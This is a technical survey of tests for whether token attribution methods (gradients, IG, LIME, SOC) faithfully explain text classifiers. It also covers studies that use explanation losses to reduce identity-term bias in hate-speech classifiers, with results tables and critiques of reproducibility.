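Most classifiers are never trained on texts with missing words. If the probability of "positive" falls when "great" is removed, the classifier may have relied on "great", or it may just handle broken sentences badly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised this objection about images and proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher replaces the top-ranked part of every image with an uninformative value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy.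 Because the new network was trained on such images, any remaining loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. On several large image datasets, many popular methods were no better than random rankings.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text, where redundancy is a problem. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a classifier might use only "great". If we mask that word and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use "liked" instead. Accuracy stays high, and a correct ranking looks wrong. Their version, Recursive ROAR, therefore computes new scores after every round:

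1. Train a classifier and score the tokens of every text.
2. Mask the top-ranked 10%.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and score the remaining tokens.
4. Mask the next 10% and repeat until no tokens are left.
5. Compare the performance at each stage with that of classifiers trained on randomly masked texts.

A test of Recursive ROAR used artificial data with 16 features. Only four carried any information, and those four were redundant with one another. Recursive ROAR gave the same performance curve as removing the features in the known correct order, but the original ROAR did not.

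Madsen and colleagues summarise each result as the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a percentage of the largest possible area. Zero means the method did no better than random masking. The table shows some of the results for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa. IG used a zero baseline and 50 steps. Diabetes consists of long hospital records, SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and bAbI-3 is an artificial question-answering task.

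| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, IG | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

IG beat the plain gradient on both film-review datasets and did clearly worse on bAbI-3. On SNLI, it was the best method for RoBERTa and the worst for the LSTM. Some of the estimates are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for IG on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa runs from about −77 to −10. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general and that IG, which takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, is rarely worth the extra computation. In their results, IG did better on sentiment classification than that conclusion suggests.

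The masks can also reveal the label, because the scores are computed for the correct class. If the program masks "bad" mostly in negative reviews, an unmasked "bad" suggests a positive review, and the next classifier can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look worse than it is, but never better.

A good result on Recursive ROAR shows that the top-ranked tokens carry information about the label that the rest of the text can't easily replace. Every round trains a new classifier, so the result can't show that a particular classifier used those tokens. A developer who wants to know whether a finished hate-speech classifier relies on the names of social groups needs a different test. Retraining is also impractical for large language models and for slow attribution methods.

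*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids repeated retraining by masking tokens while fine-tuning the classifier, so that masked texts resemble its training data. The deletion test can then be run on the classifier itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within some tolerance, and the model was trained on inputs changed in the same way. By this definition, ordinary deletion tests are not valid for most existing classifiers. However, the developer has to plan for the test before training, and training with masks may change which words the classifier relies on.

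### Planted shortcuts

A deletion test has no right answer to compare with. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created one by planting invented tokens that determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: token A means class 0 and token B means class 1.
- Token in context: A or B determines the label only if a third invented token is also in the text.
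- Ordered pair: A and B both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

A program makes a training example by inserting the tokens at random positions in a real text and setting the label according to the rule. The researchers added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the token does not predict the label by itself.

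They then checked that the classifier relies on the shortcut. On test texts that all contain it, the BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. Nothing else in those texts predicts the label, so the classifiers trained on the mixed data must have used the planted tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the three shortcuts.

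The main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens ranked in the top k, where k is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. The table gives precision for BERT on SST2, IMDB and Toxicity (a set of Wikipedia comments). The IG rows show attributions for the logit unless labeled otherwise.

| Method | SST2, single token | IMDB, single token | Toxicity, single token | SST2, ordered pair |
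|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| IG, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| IG, mask baseline, probability | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Ranking tokens by the gradient's length finds the shortcut almost every time, while IG often misses a token that decides the label by itself. IG's results also depend heavily on its settings. On IMDB, changing the baseline from the mask token to padding lowers its precision from 0.99 to 0.28. On Toxicity, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowers it from 0.69 to 0.28. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 makes little difference, though. With a zero baseline, IG has the same precision as gradient times input on all nine combinations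 of dataset and shortcut.

These results mostly support Enguehard's preference for the mask token over padding, although padding does slightly better for the single token on SST2. They count against the zero baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommended and Madsen and colleagues used.

Scoring each token by the average of its gradient vector's entries, instead of the vector's length, lowers the plain gradient's precision on the SST2 single-token shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged the entries for both the gradient and IG, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time. But a length is never negative, so the length-based score, which did best on BERT, doesn't show a developer which class a token supports.

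The ranking of the methods changes on the LSTM. IG with a zero baseline and gradient times input both find the single token at least 99% of the time on all three datasets, while the gradient's length finds it only 37% of the time on Toxicity. A method's score on an easy shortcut is also a poor guide to its score on a harder one. On IMDB, gradient times input falls from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context.

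Failing this test is strong evidence against a method in that configuration, because we know the token mattered. A method that passes can find a simple rule about words when that rule alone decides the label, but real classifiers usually combine many weak cues, and the right ranking of those is unknown. Madsen and colleagues consider the planted shortcut the most valid of the earlier tests, but note that a classifier may behave very differently on texts without one. Bastings and colleagues computed every result from one run and one checkpoint, so we don't know how much the figures would vary with retraining.

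None of these studies tested SOC, and no published deletion, retraining or planted-shortcut test appears to include it. Judging from its definition, SOC should find a single planted token about as well as occlusion does, because that token decides the label whatever its neighbours are. The token in context should be harder to find. In a short SST2 sentence, SOC resamples most of the words around A, including the third token that must be present for A to decide the label. If the language model restores that token in 5% of the samples, A gets only about 5% of its occlusion score. Scoring the two tokens as a phrase would help only if they were next to each other, and in this test they can be up to 50 tokens apart.

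### Classifiers with nothing to find

The labels can also be random, so that no token should rank first. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on artificial sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. The classifiers performed at chance level, as expected. For each of ten training runs, the researchers recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first in 1,000 test sequences.

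An unbiased method would pick its top token equally often from each of the 20 positions. In every combination of model, method and dataset, the patterns differed from random choice by more than noise could explain. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly preferred the start of the sequence. IG was more even across positions but chose full stops more often than commas. Kamp and colleagues also found that, of the two models, the one more biased towards positions was less biased towards particular tokens, and that the newer model was not less biased overall.

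A steady preference for the first position is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the method is wrong. A network trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and that function may depend more on the first token than on the others. Kamp and colleagues try to separate the method's effect from the network's by comparing methods on the same network, since a preference that only one method shows can't come from the network alone. Random scores would produce an even spread across positions, so an even spread can't show that a method works.

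### Disagreement between methods

Users often encounter the problem of faithfulness when two methods highlight different words. In a film-review sentence that Bastings and colleagues ran through BERT, the gradient's length gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and IG gave it a middling one. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have found support for either answer.

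*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced several measures of disagreement between attribution methods, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines as follows. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign, and rank agreement counts only those that have the same rank. Rank correlation compares the order of all the features and runs from −1 to +1. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2022 study compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

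Overlap between top-k lists depends on the length of the text. Two random rankings of a 20-token sentence share 25% of their top five tokens on average, but for an eight-token sentence they share more than 60%. Top-k agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the agreement expected from random scores. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) compares IG, the plain gradient, LIME, a Shapley method and others on sentence pairs, and chooses k dynamically instead of fixing it for the whole dataset.

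Some disagreement is inevitable because methods such as occlusion, IG and contextual decomposition define a contribution differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only when methods use the same baseline, path, set of altered inputs and rule for the value of a partial input. It advises users to check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units before comparing these choices. For instance, a logit score for word pieces and a probability score for whole words measure different things.

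The 2022 study found that practitioners often resolve disagreements between explanation methods with ad hoc rules of thumb. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* instead makes agreement between methods a training objective for the model. This gives users consistent explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Attribution methods can agree with one another and still misjudge what a model uses. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used several methods to score internal features of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, during sentiment classification on SST-2. They then changed the features directly to measure their effects. The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects. The experiment tested features inside the network, not tokens, so the gap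 may differ in size for tokens. The same reasoning still applies, because methods that share an approximation will also share its errors.

A method whose top tokens differ greatly from those of other methods may still deserve suspicion. In Kamp and colleagues' experiments, the method that differed most was also the most biased, both on the artificial data and on real sentences about cause and effect.

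### Tests on large language models

A language model can also explain its answer by listing the words behind it. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared these self-explanations with human rationales and with attribution scores from LRP and gradient times input. The revised version covers Mistral-7B, Llama3.1-8B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B. For the deletion test, they used film-review sentences and news articles that may contain signs of forced labour, and kept only the texts the model classified correctly. They masked the chosen tokens step by step and measured how far the correct answer's lead over the alternative fell.

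Masking the words the models named produced the steepest fall, especially over the first 5–10% of tokens. By this measure, the self-explanations were at least as faithful as the human rationales, and both were better than the attribution scores at finding the first few important tokens. LRP did consistently better than gradient times input.

The comparison favored the human rationales and self-explanations, though. Both are unordered sets of words, so Brandl and Eberle had to choose an order for masking them. They tested the words' effects on the model and masked the most influential words first. For the attribution methods, they followed each method's own ranking. When they masked the self-explanation words in random order, the fall was much smaller. The study therefore shows that the models' lists contain influential words, but not that a model can rank them better than LRP does.

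Brandl and Eberle measured plausibility with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On English film reviews, agreement between self-explanations and human rationales was mostly 0.4 to 0.6. On news articles about the abuse of vulnerable workers, it was only 0.12 to 0.17. Length may explain part of the difference, since the news articles average 945 tokens and the film-review sentences about 20.

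The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the input. Liu and colleagues found a similar concentration on early tokens for IG. A high score for the marker may be correct, because the model uses the marker in its processing, but it doesn't help someone looking for evidence of forced labour. In the news articles, the methods also gave high scores to publishers, dates and links. These could be shortcuts that the classifier uses, like the message headers found with LIME in the newsgroup posts, or they could be noise in the scores. A planted-shortcut test on these models could help tell which.

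*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies the effect of removing attention layers, still relies on deletion to measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using the top 10% to 50% of tokens as ranked by LIME and a Shapley method. Huang and Chan examined a softer version of the tests, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 to keep the altered texts closer to normal ones. The soft sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, and the soft comprehensiveness test removes it with that probability, so neither needs a cutoff in the ranking. Both measure how much the model's distribution over the next token changes.

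Huang and Chan found that the soft tests favour methods with high average scores, because those methods keep more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and IG kept 18, and random scores beat IG on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089. Raising every score to a power α corrects for this, with α chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the tokens. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 keep 65% of the tokens on average. An α of about 1.88 changes them to 0.82 and 0.18, which keep half of the tokens on average and preserve the order.

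After this correction, IG did better than random scores on sufficiency in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Its averages over five datasets were 0.504 against 0.427 in one model and 0.458 against 0.365 in the other. On comprehensiveness, IG scored higher in one model (0.864 against 0.779) and tied in the other (0.499 for both). On SST2, random scores did better than IG on comprehensiveness in both models (0.312 against 0.304 and 0.466 against 0.435). IG used only 16 steps, so it might have done better with a more accurate integral.

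Most of the other methods also performed poorly. On SST2 with Llama, they began to beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the rankings put the wrong tokens first or the model needs more context than a few correctly chosen words provide.

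## Training experiments that set the scores of listed words

Names of social groups appear so often in abusive comments that a classifier can learn to treat the names themselves as abuse. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, describe a convolutional network that gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" only 8.5%. IG attributed most of the first prediction to the word "gay". A developer who sees such a score can add the word to a list and train the classifier to bring the word's score close to a target. The developer doesn't have to annotate individual texts or set targets for the other tokens' scores.

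### The explanation loss and its cost

Let aᵢ be the attribution score of token i, tᵢ its target, and S the set of listed tokens in a text. The training objective becomes

L = L_class + λ · Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)², with the sum over the tokens in S.

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, which penalises wrong labels. The second term is the explanation loss, and λ sets its strength. Tokens not on the list have no target, so they add nothing to this loss. Researchers call this kind of training explanation regularisation. The guided method is the attribution method that supplies the scores, and the unregularised model is the model with λ = 0.

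To reduce the loss, the optimiser has to compute how a small change in each weight θ would change the scores. An IG score is itself computed from slopes of the output with respect to the input, so this takes a derivative of a derivative, ∂²F/∂θ∂xᵢ. We can work this out by hand if we give the toy classifier one trainable weight, F = g − θng. For the text "not good", the slope for "good" at position α on the line is 1 − θα. The IG score is the average of this slope, 1 − θ/2, and its derivative with respect to θ is −½. In a deep network, the software has to record the backward pass that computes the slopes and then backpropagate through that record, for every step on the line.

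A SOC score averages differences between outputs and contains no gradients, so its derivative is the average difference between the outputs' derivatives, which ordinary backpropagation computes. With K samples of the neighbouring words, each listed word requires 2K extra forward passes and backpropagation through them. Plain occlusion requires only one extra forward pass per listed word, because the classifier has already processed the original text.

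### Setting IG scores to zero

Liu and Avci trained their network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, of which 9.7% were toxic. They listed identity terms such as "gay", "lesbian" and "teenage", gave each a target score of 0, and used 50 steps to compute IG scores for the probability of "toxic". A strength λ of one million gave the best results on separate validation data. At that strength, a single score of 0.001 adds 1 to a comment's loss.

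They treated the interpolated embeddings along the line as constants when differentiating the explanation loss, so this loss did not change the word embeddings directly. One reason was that second derivatives involving the whole embedding matrix are slow to compute. The other was that differentiating through the interpolation would break IG's axioms. This is hard to follow, since the axioms concern the scores, which are the same either way. The classification loss still updated the embeddings as the rest of the network adapted. In the unregularised model, the words closest to "gay" were insults and swear words. After training with the explanation loss, the closest was the padding token.

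Liu and Avci compared their method with two simpler ones. The first multiplies the classification loss by 10 for every comment that contains an identity term. The second replaces all identity terms with the same placeholder token. They tested the classifiers on real comments and on synthetic sentences made by inserting each identity term into templates such as "Being … is wonderful" and "I hate …".

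The table gives averages over five runs. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags). The false-positive gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, so it can exceed 1.

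| Training | F1, real | AUC, real | AUC, synthetic | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 0.728 | 0.948 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on identity comments | 0.739 | 0.953 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Placeholder token | 0.607 | 0.904 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IG explanation loss | 0.752 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| IG explanation loss added after normal training | 0.720 | 0.954 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

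The explanation loss almost eliminated both gaps and raised the synthetic AUC from 0.885 to 0.952. The model now assigned "I am gay" a 14.1% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 14.4%. The synthetic test doesn't use attribution scores. It swaps one identity term for another and compares the predictions, which hardly changed. The lower attribution scores therefore went with a real change in behaviour here, although the optimiser could in principle have lowered them just by making positive and negative slopes cancel.

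The placeholder necessarily closes the gaps, because the classifier can't tell one identity term from another. It also lowered F1 on real comments by 12 points. The explanation loss raised F1 by 2.4 points, but this gain is less certain. Liu and Avci report a maximum variance of 0.012 for these results, which would mean a standard deviation of 0.11, or 11 points, much larger than the gain. Even if they meant that the standard deviation was 0.012, five runs would give only moderate evidence of an improvement.

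Liu and Avci note that the classifier learns to disregard an identity term even where someone uses the term itself as an insult. Testing on the templates can't detect this drawback of closing the gaps. Liu and Avci add that the synthetic sentences may contain the biases of the people who wrote them.

Training with the explanation loss took 30 minutes instead of 1 on the same graphics processor. With 10 steps instead of 50, it took 6 minutes, but Liu and Avci give no accuracy or bias results for that setting. A developer who already has a trained classifier can save time by training it further with the explanation loss. Two more passes through the data were enough to close the false-positive gap (last row of the table).

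### Raising the scores of toxic words

The same loss can also raise scores. Liu and Avci listed toxic words, gave them a target score of 1, and trained on small parts of the Wikipedia data. With 5% of the comments, or about 4,800, the explanation loss raised the average score of "hell" from 0.002 in the unregularised model to 0.673. With 1% of the comments, it raised the score only from −0.002 to 0.035. The loss also made the classifier much more accurate than the unregularised model at both sizes. This advantage shrank as the training data grew and the classifier learned the toxic words from the labels.

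They also tested a rule that calls a comment toxic if it contains any word on the list. Both classifiers did worse than this rule on the smallest training sets and did better only with more data. The explanation loss therefore helped the network most on training sets so small that the developer would have done better by using the list directly.

A target of 1 is also impossible to meet in many comments. By completeness, the scores sum to a change in probability, which can't exceed 1. If a comment contains two listed words, both can reach their target only if the other tokens' scores total −1 or less. The target therefore pushes the listed words' scores up, but it isn't a realistic estimate of what each word should contribute.

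### SOC scores in BERT

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) replaced IG with SOC and the convolutional network with BERT. They trained classifiers on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. An ordinary BERT classifier gave the label "hateful" to a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred between black Africans.

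The list contains 25 group identifiers, such as "muslim", "black" and "women", picked from the words with the largest weights in a bag-of-words classifier trained on Gab. Ten of them were also among the most heavily weighted words for Stormfront. The explanation loss is the sum of the squared SOC scores of the listed words in a post, so the target for each score is 0. Each score measures a word's contribution to the difference between the logits for "hate" and "non-hate".

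Kennedy and colleagues compared this loss with two alternatives. One deletes the listed words from all training and test texts, and the other penalises plain occlusion scores instead of SOC scores. They measured F1 on held-out posts from the same site and accuracy on *New York Times* articles that contain the listed words. The articles are out-of-domain data, meaning they come from a different source than the training data. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so any article the classifier flags counts as a false positive. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs, in per cent, with the strength of the explanation loss in brackets.

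| Training | Gab, F1 | Gab, news accuracy | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 | 55.4 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 4.1 |
| Word removal | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 | 54.6 ± 1.7 | 92.5 ± 3.4 |
| Occlusion (0.1) | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 | 53.8 ± 1.3 | 95.4 ± 2.3 |
| SOC (0.1) | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 | 55.6 ± 1.1 | 93.9 ± 3.6 |
| SOC (1.0) | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 95.4 ± 2.0 |

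SOC clearly reduced false positives at the higher strength, 1.0. After training on Gab, the unregularised model flagged 22% of the news articles and the model with SOC flagged 10%. With ten runs each, that difference is about seven standard errors. The evidence that SOC also improves hate speech detection is weaker. F1 rose by 1.6 points at strength 0.1, but this is only about one and a half standard errors and could be chance. At 1.0, F1 fell by 1.2 points. On Stormfront, F1 hardly changed at either strength.

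Word removal reduced false positives as much as SOC at strength 1.0 did, but lowered F1 on Gab by 4.5 points. The classifier missed more hateful posts, with recall falling from 66.8% to 60.1%, because the words that identified whom a post was about had been removed. Plain occlusion lowered F1 by a similar amount, but Kennedy and colleagues tried it at only one strength, so we don't know whether a weaker penalty would have matched SOC.

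Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by their average SOC score before and after training. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places and "jews" fell 773, while "poisoned", "rotting" and "infection" moved into the top 20. They conclude that the classifier learned from the dehumanising language around the identifiers. But "ought", "alive" and "stayed", which have no obvious connection with hate, also moved into the top 20. The explanation loss was designed to lower the identifiers' ranks, so the news test is better evidence that the classifier relies on them less.

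The loss did not generally help a classifier trained on one site detect hate speech on the other. F1 fell from 42.8 to 39.2 with SOC at 1.0 when the classifier was trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront. In the opposite direction, it rose from 53.8 to 56.8, with standard deviations of about 4 to 5 points.

One pass through the Gab data took 5 minutes for the unregularised model, almost 13 with occlusion and almost 20 with SOC. Memory use rose by only 7%. Kennedy and colleagues contrast the fourfold increase in time with SOC with the thirtyfold increase that Liu and Avci reported for a much smaller network, and attribute the difference to IG's need for "gradients over gradients". They also saved time by taking only five samples of the neighbouring words for each score during training, compared with 20 when inspecting the finished models.

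### Why SOC can leave context effects intact

A classifier should react to a group's name differently in a hateful sentence than in a harmless one. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a penalty on sampling and occlusion (SOC) scores allows this, because a word's SOC score excludes the effect of combining the word with its neighbours.

Let w be 1 if the identity term is present and 0 if it is absent. Let c be +1 in a hateful context and −1 in a harmless one, with both equally common, and let the output be F = wc. The term raises the output in hateful contexts, lowers it in harmless ones and has no effect on average. The squared scores of w are

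- occlusion: F(1, c) − F(0, c) = c, so the penalty is 1
- IG with a baseline of zero: the slope for w at position α is αc, which averages c/2, so the penalty is ¼
- SOC: resampling the context gives +1 and −1 equally often, which averages 0, so the penalty is 0.

Penalties on occlusion scores and on integrated gradients scores both penalise a classifier that behaves as the developer wants, and the optimiser can reduce the penalty only by weakening the interaction between the listed word and its context.

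If the classifier also has a bias, so that the term raises its output by b in every context, then F = bw + kwc, where k is the size of the interaction. Averaged over the two contexts, the penalties are b² + k² for occlusion, b² + k²/4 for IG and b² for SOC. SOC penalises only the bias, the part that makes the classifier flag harmless news.

The result for SOC assumes an exact average. With K random samples, the context values rarely cancel completely, and squaring the score turns the leftover noise into a penalty, so the expected total is b² + k²/K. With the five samples that Kennedy and colleagues used in training, this is b² + k²/5, only slightly lower than IG's b² + k²/4. Taking more samples reduces the extra term. Multiplying the averages of two independent sets of samples, instead of squaring one average, removes it on average because the errors are independent.

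SOC also resamples only the words near the listed one, within a window that Kennedy and colleagues set to five words in training. If the words that make a post hateful are outside this window, such as in the next sentence, they stay fixed in every sample, and SOC penalises their interaction with the group's name in full, as occlusion does.

The result also depends on the language model that fills the gaps. If it produces hateful contexts for the term three times out of four, the average of c is ½ and the SOC score is b + k/2. The optimiser can then bring the score to zero by setting b to −k/2. The interaction remains, but the term now counts, on average, as evidence against hate when the two contexts are equally common.

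In the example, SOC at strength 1.0 with five samples puts a penalty of 0.2k² on the interaction, while occlusion at strength 0.1 puts only 0.1k². If protecting the interaction were the whole explanation, SOC at 1.0 should have harmed the detection of hate speech more than occlusion did. On Gab, however, its F1 was 2.5 points higher than occlusion's, a difference of only about two standard errors. The example may be too simple to describe BERT, but the experiment doesn't establish that SOC did better for the reason given in its paper. A test with more samples at the same strength would help to settle this.

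### Attempts to repeat the Gab result

The *Reproducibility Report* reran most of the experiment with code based on the original. It obtained these results on Gab:

| Training | F1 | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 60.1 ± 7.1 | 70.5 ± 4.7 |
| Word removal | 57.8 ± 3.6 | 84.4 ± 3.2 |
| Occlusion (0.1) | 56.5 ± 7.2 | 90.2 ± 1.1 |
| SOC (0.1) | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 74.6 ± 5.7 |

Every F1 score is 5 to 8 points lower than in the original. The report suggests that its different hardware may be the cause, but an older graphics processor would normally affect speed, not accuracy. The pattern is still much the same. SOC had the highest F1 and a small advantage over the unregularised model on news, while word removal and occlusion reduced false positives more but detected less hate speech. The report counts two of the original claims as not reproduced. One concerns training times, which were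 longer on its hardware. The other is that SOC's main advantage over word removal is higher recall. Yet the report's own recall figures are 66.2% for SOC and 56.0% for word removal, a larger difference than in the original.

The rerun on Gab did not include SOC at 1.0, the setting with the clearest original result. The rerun on Stormfront did include it, but SOC did not reduce false positives there. Accuracy on news was 90.9%, compared with 91.9% for the unregularised model.

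The report also added a set of Twitter posts, on which F1 rose from 51.6 to 66.4 with SOC and to 69.1 with occlusion. These figures deserve caution because the standard deviations given for SOC's precision, recall and F1 are identical to those Kennedy and colleagues published for Stormfront, yet according to the report there was no time for several SOC runs.

Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022), in *Power of Explanations*, found a less favourable result on Gab. They split the corpus into training and test posts differently, trained BERT with ten random seeds, and applied the SOC penalty to the original 25 words at strength 0.1. Precision and recall both fell, and F1 dropped from 48.6 ± 1.8 to 44.9 ± 1.3. The scores are lower than in the other two studies partly because only about 10% of these test posts are hateful, compared with 23% in Kennedy and colleagues' test set. That difference doesn't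 explain why the penalty reduced F1 here and slightly raised it there. Cai and colleagues also describe SOC as masking the neighbours at random instead of sampling replacements from a language model, so the two penalties may not have been the same. They did not use the news articles.

These experiments give fairly good evidence that a strong enough penalty on SOC scores reduces false positives in models trained on Gab. They do not support the claim that the penalty reliably improves hate speech detection.

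### Which words to put on the list

Cai and colleagues blame the loss in F1 partly on the list itself. Some of the 25 words, such as "race" and "brown", had low SOC scores before any intervention. The list also omitted words that the classifier misused, such as "immigrant" and "liberal". They therefore built the list during training:

1. Train normally for 1,000 updates. Every 50 updates, record for each word the share of posts containing it that are harmless but flagged as hateful.
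2. If this share repeatedly exceeds 65%, compute the word's SOC score, and list the word if the score exceeds 0.45.
3. Train for 1,000 updates with the explanation loss, applied only to posts that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Train for another 1,000 updates without it.

The first filter leaves only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for the compute-heavy SOC step. The final F1 was 48.0 ± 1.5, close to the unregularised model's 48.6. Precision rose from 41.5% to 45.1% and recall fell from 59.2% to 52.5%, so the classifier raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate speech.

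The automatic list contained 12 of the 25 original words. It also contained "nazi" and "racist", which are sometimes real evidence of abuse. It left out "homosexual" and "transgender" because most posts in which the classifier relied on them were hateful. The method finds only words that cause wrong predictions, so it can't detect when a classifier makes a correct prediction for a bad reason.

The scores of those two words fell by more than half anyway. To find out why, Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with only six listed words, including "muslims", "islam" and "jews". The scores of "muslim", "islamic" and "jewish" fell with them, while the scores of words with less similar embeddings followed less closely. An incomplete list can therefore also affect words it leaves out. This is also a reason to keep the list short, because the penalty changes the scores of words that nobody chose.

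Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, used a method that needs no word list. Their loss is lower when BERT spreads each token's attention over many other tokens, so that no single word dominates. They measure the spread by the entropy, −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ, where aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j. The entropy is 0 when all the attention is on one token and 0.69 when it is divided equally between two. The loss subtracts each layer's average entropy, multiplied by a strength setting.

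They compared this with the SOC penalty on English and Italian texts about women, some of them misogynistic, and on English tweets with various targets. In the table, AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a hateful synthetic sentence that lacks a given identity term above a harmless one that contains it, averaged over the terms. F1 is measured for the hateful class on real texts. Both are percentages.

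| Training | English misogyny, AUC | English misogyny, F1 | Italian misogyny, AUC | Italian misogyny, F1 | Tweets, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 66.6 | 70.2 | 47.5 | 83.6 | 67.1 |
| SOC | 76.6 | 60.5 | 45.9 | 81.7 | 55.6 |
| SOC, missing identity terms | 67.4 | 43.7 | – | – | – |
| Attention entropy | 75.2 | 70.8 | 48.7 | 84.7 | 71.3 |

On the English misogyny data, SOC reduced bias about as much as attention entropy did but lowered F1 by almost 10 points. When identity terms were missing from the list, most of the bias reduction disappeared and F1 fell much further. On the tweets, SOC made the bias worse. F1 is a poor measure on the real tweets because 88% of them are hateful, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 93.8. The Italian results don't show that any method is better, because every AUC is below 50, the value for guessing.

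Attanasio and colleagues compared SOC with their own method, and SOC might have done better with more tuning. Their result still shows that a word list made for one dataset can fail on another. Words missing from the list got very little protection on these data, although *Power of Explanations* suggests that having embeddings similar to those of listed words should give them some.

### Comparisons of guided methods

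In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared training guided by several attribution methods with older ways of reducing bias. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on comments from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and penalised the scores of words that refer to race, gender or religion. They computed these scores with attention, attention rollout, the gradient, gradient times input, occlusion and, in one case, IG, but did not test SOC.

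Wang and colleagues mainly measure bias for a single text by individual unfairness, which is how much the probability of the predicted class changes when the words for one group are replaced with the words for another. They also measure differences between groups in accuracy, false-positive rate and false-negative rate. They chose the strength of the penalty by looking for the best balance of accuracy and fairness on validation data. Dimanov and colleagues (2020) had tuned for accuracy alone and found that such penalties could make a model less fair. Wang and colleagues attribute the different outcome to the difference in tuning.

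Most guided methods substantially reduced the difference in false-negative rates with little loss of accuracy. Gradient times input gave a good balance across models, and attention did well on BERT. But Wang and colleagues selected a separate model for each measure of fairness, so their results don't show that the single model a developer has to deploy would improve on all the measures.

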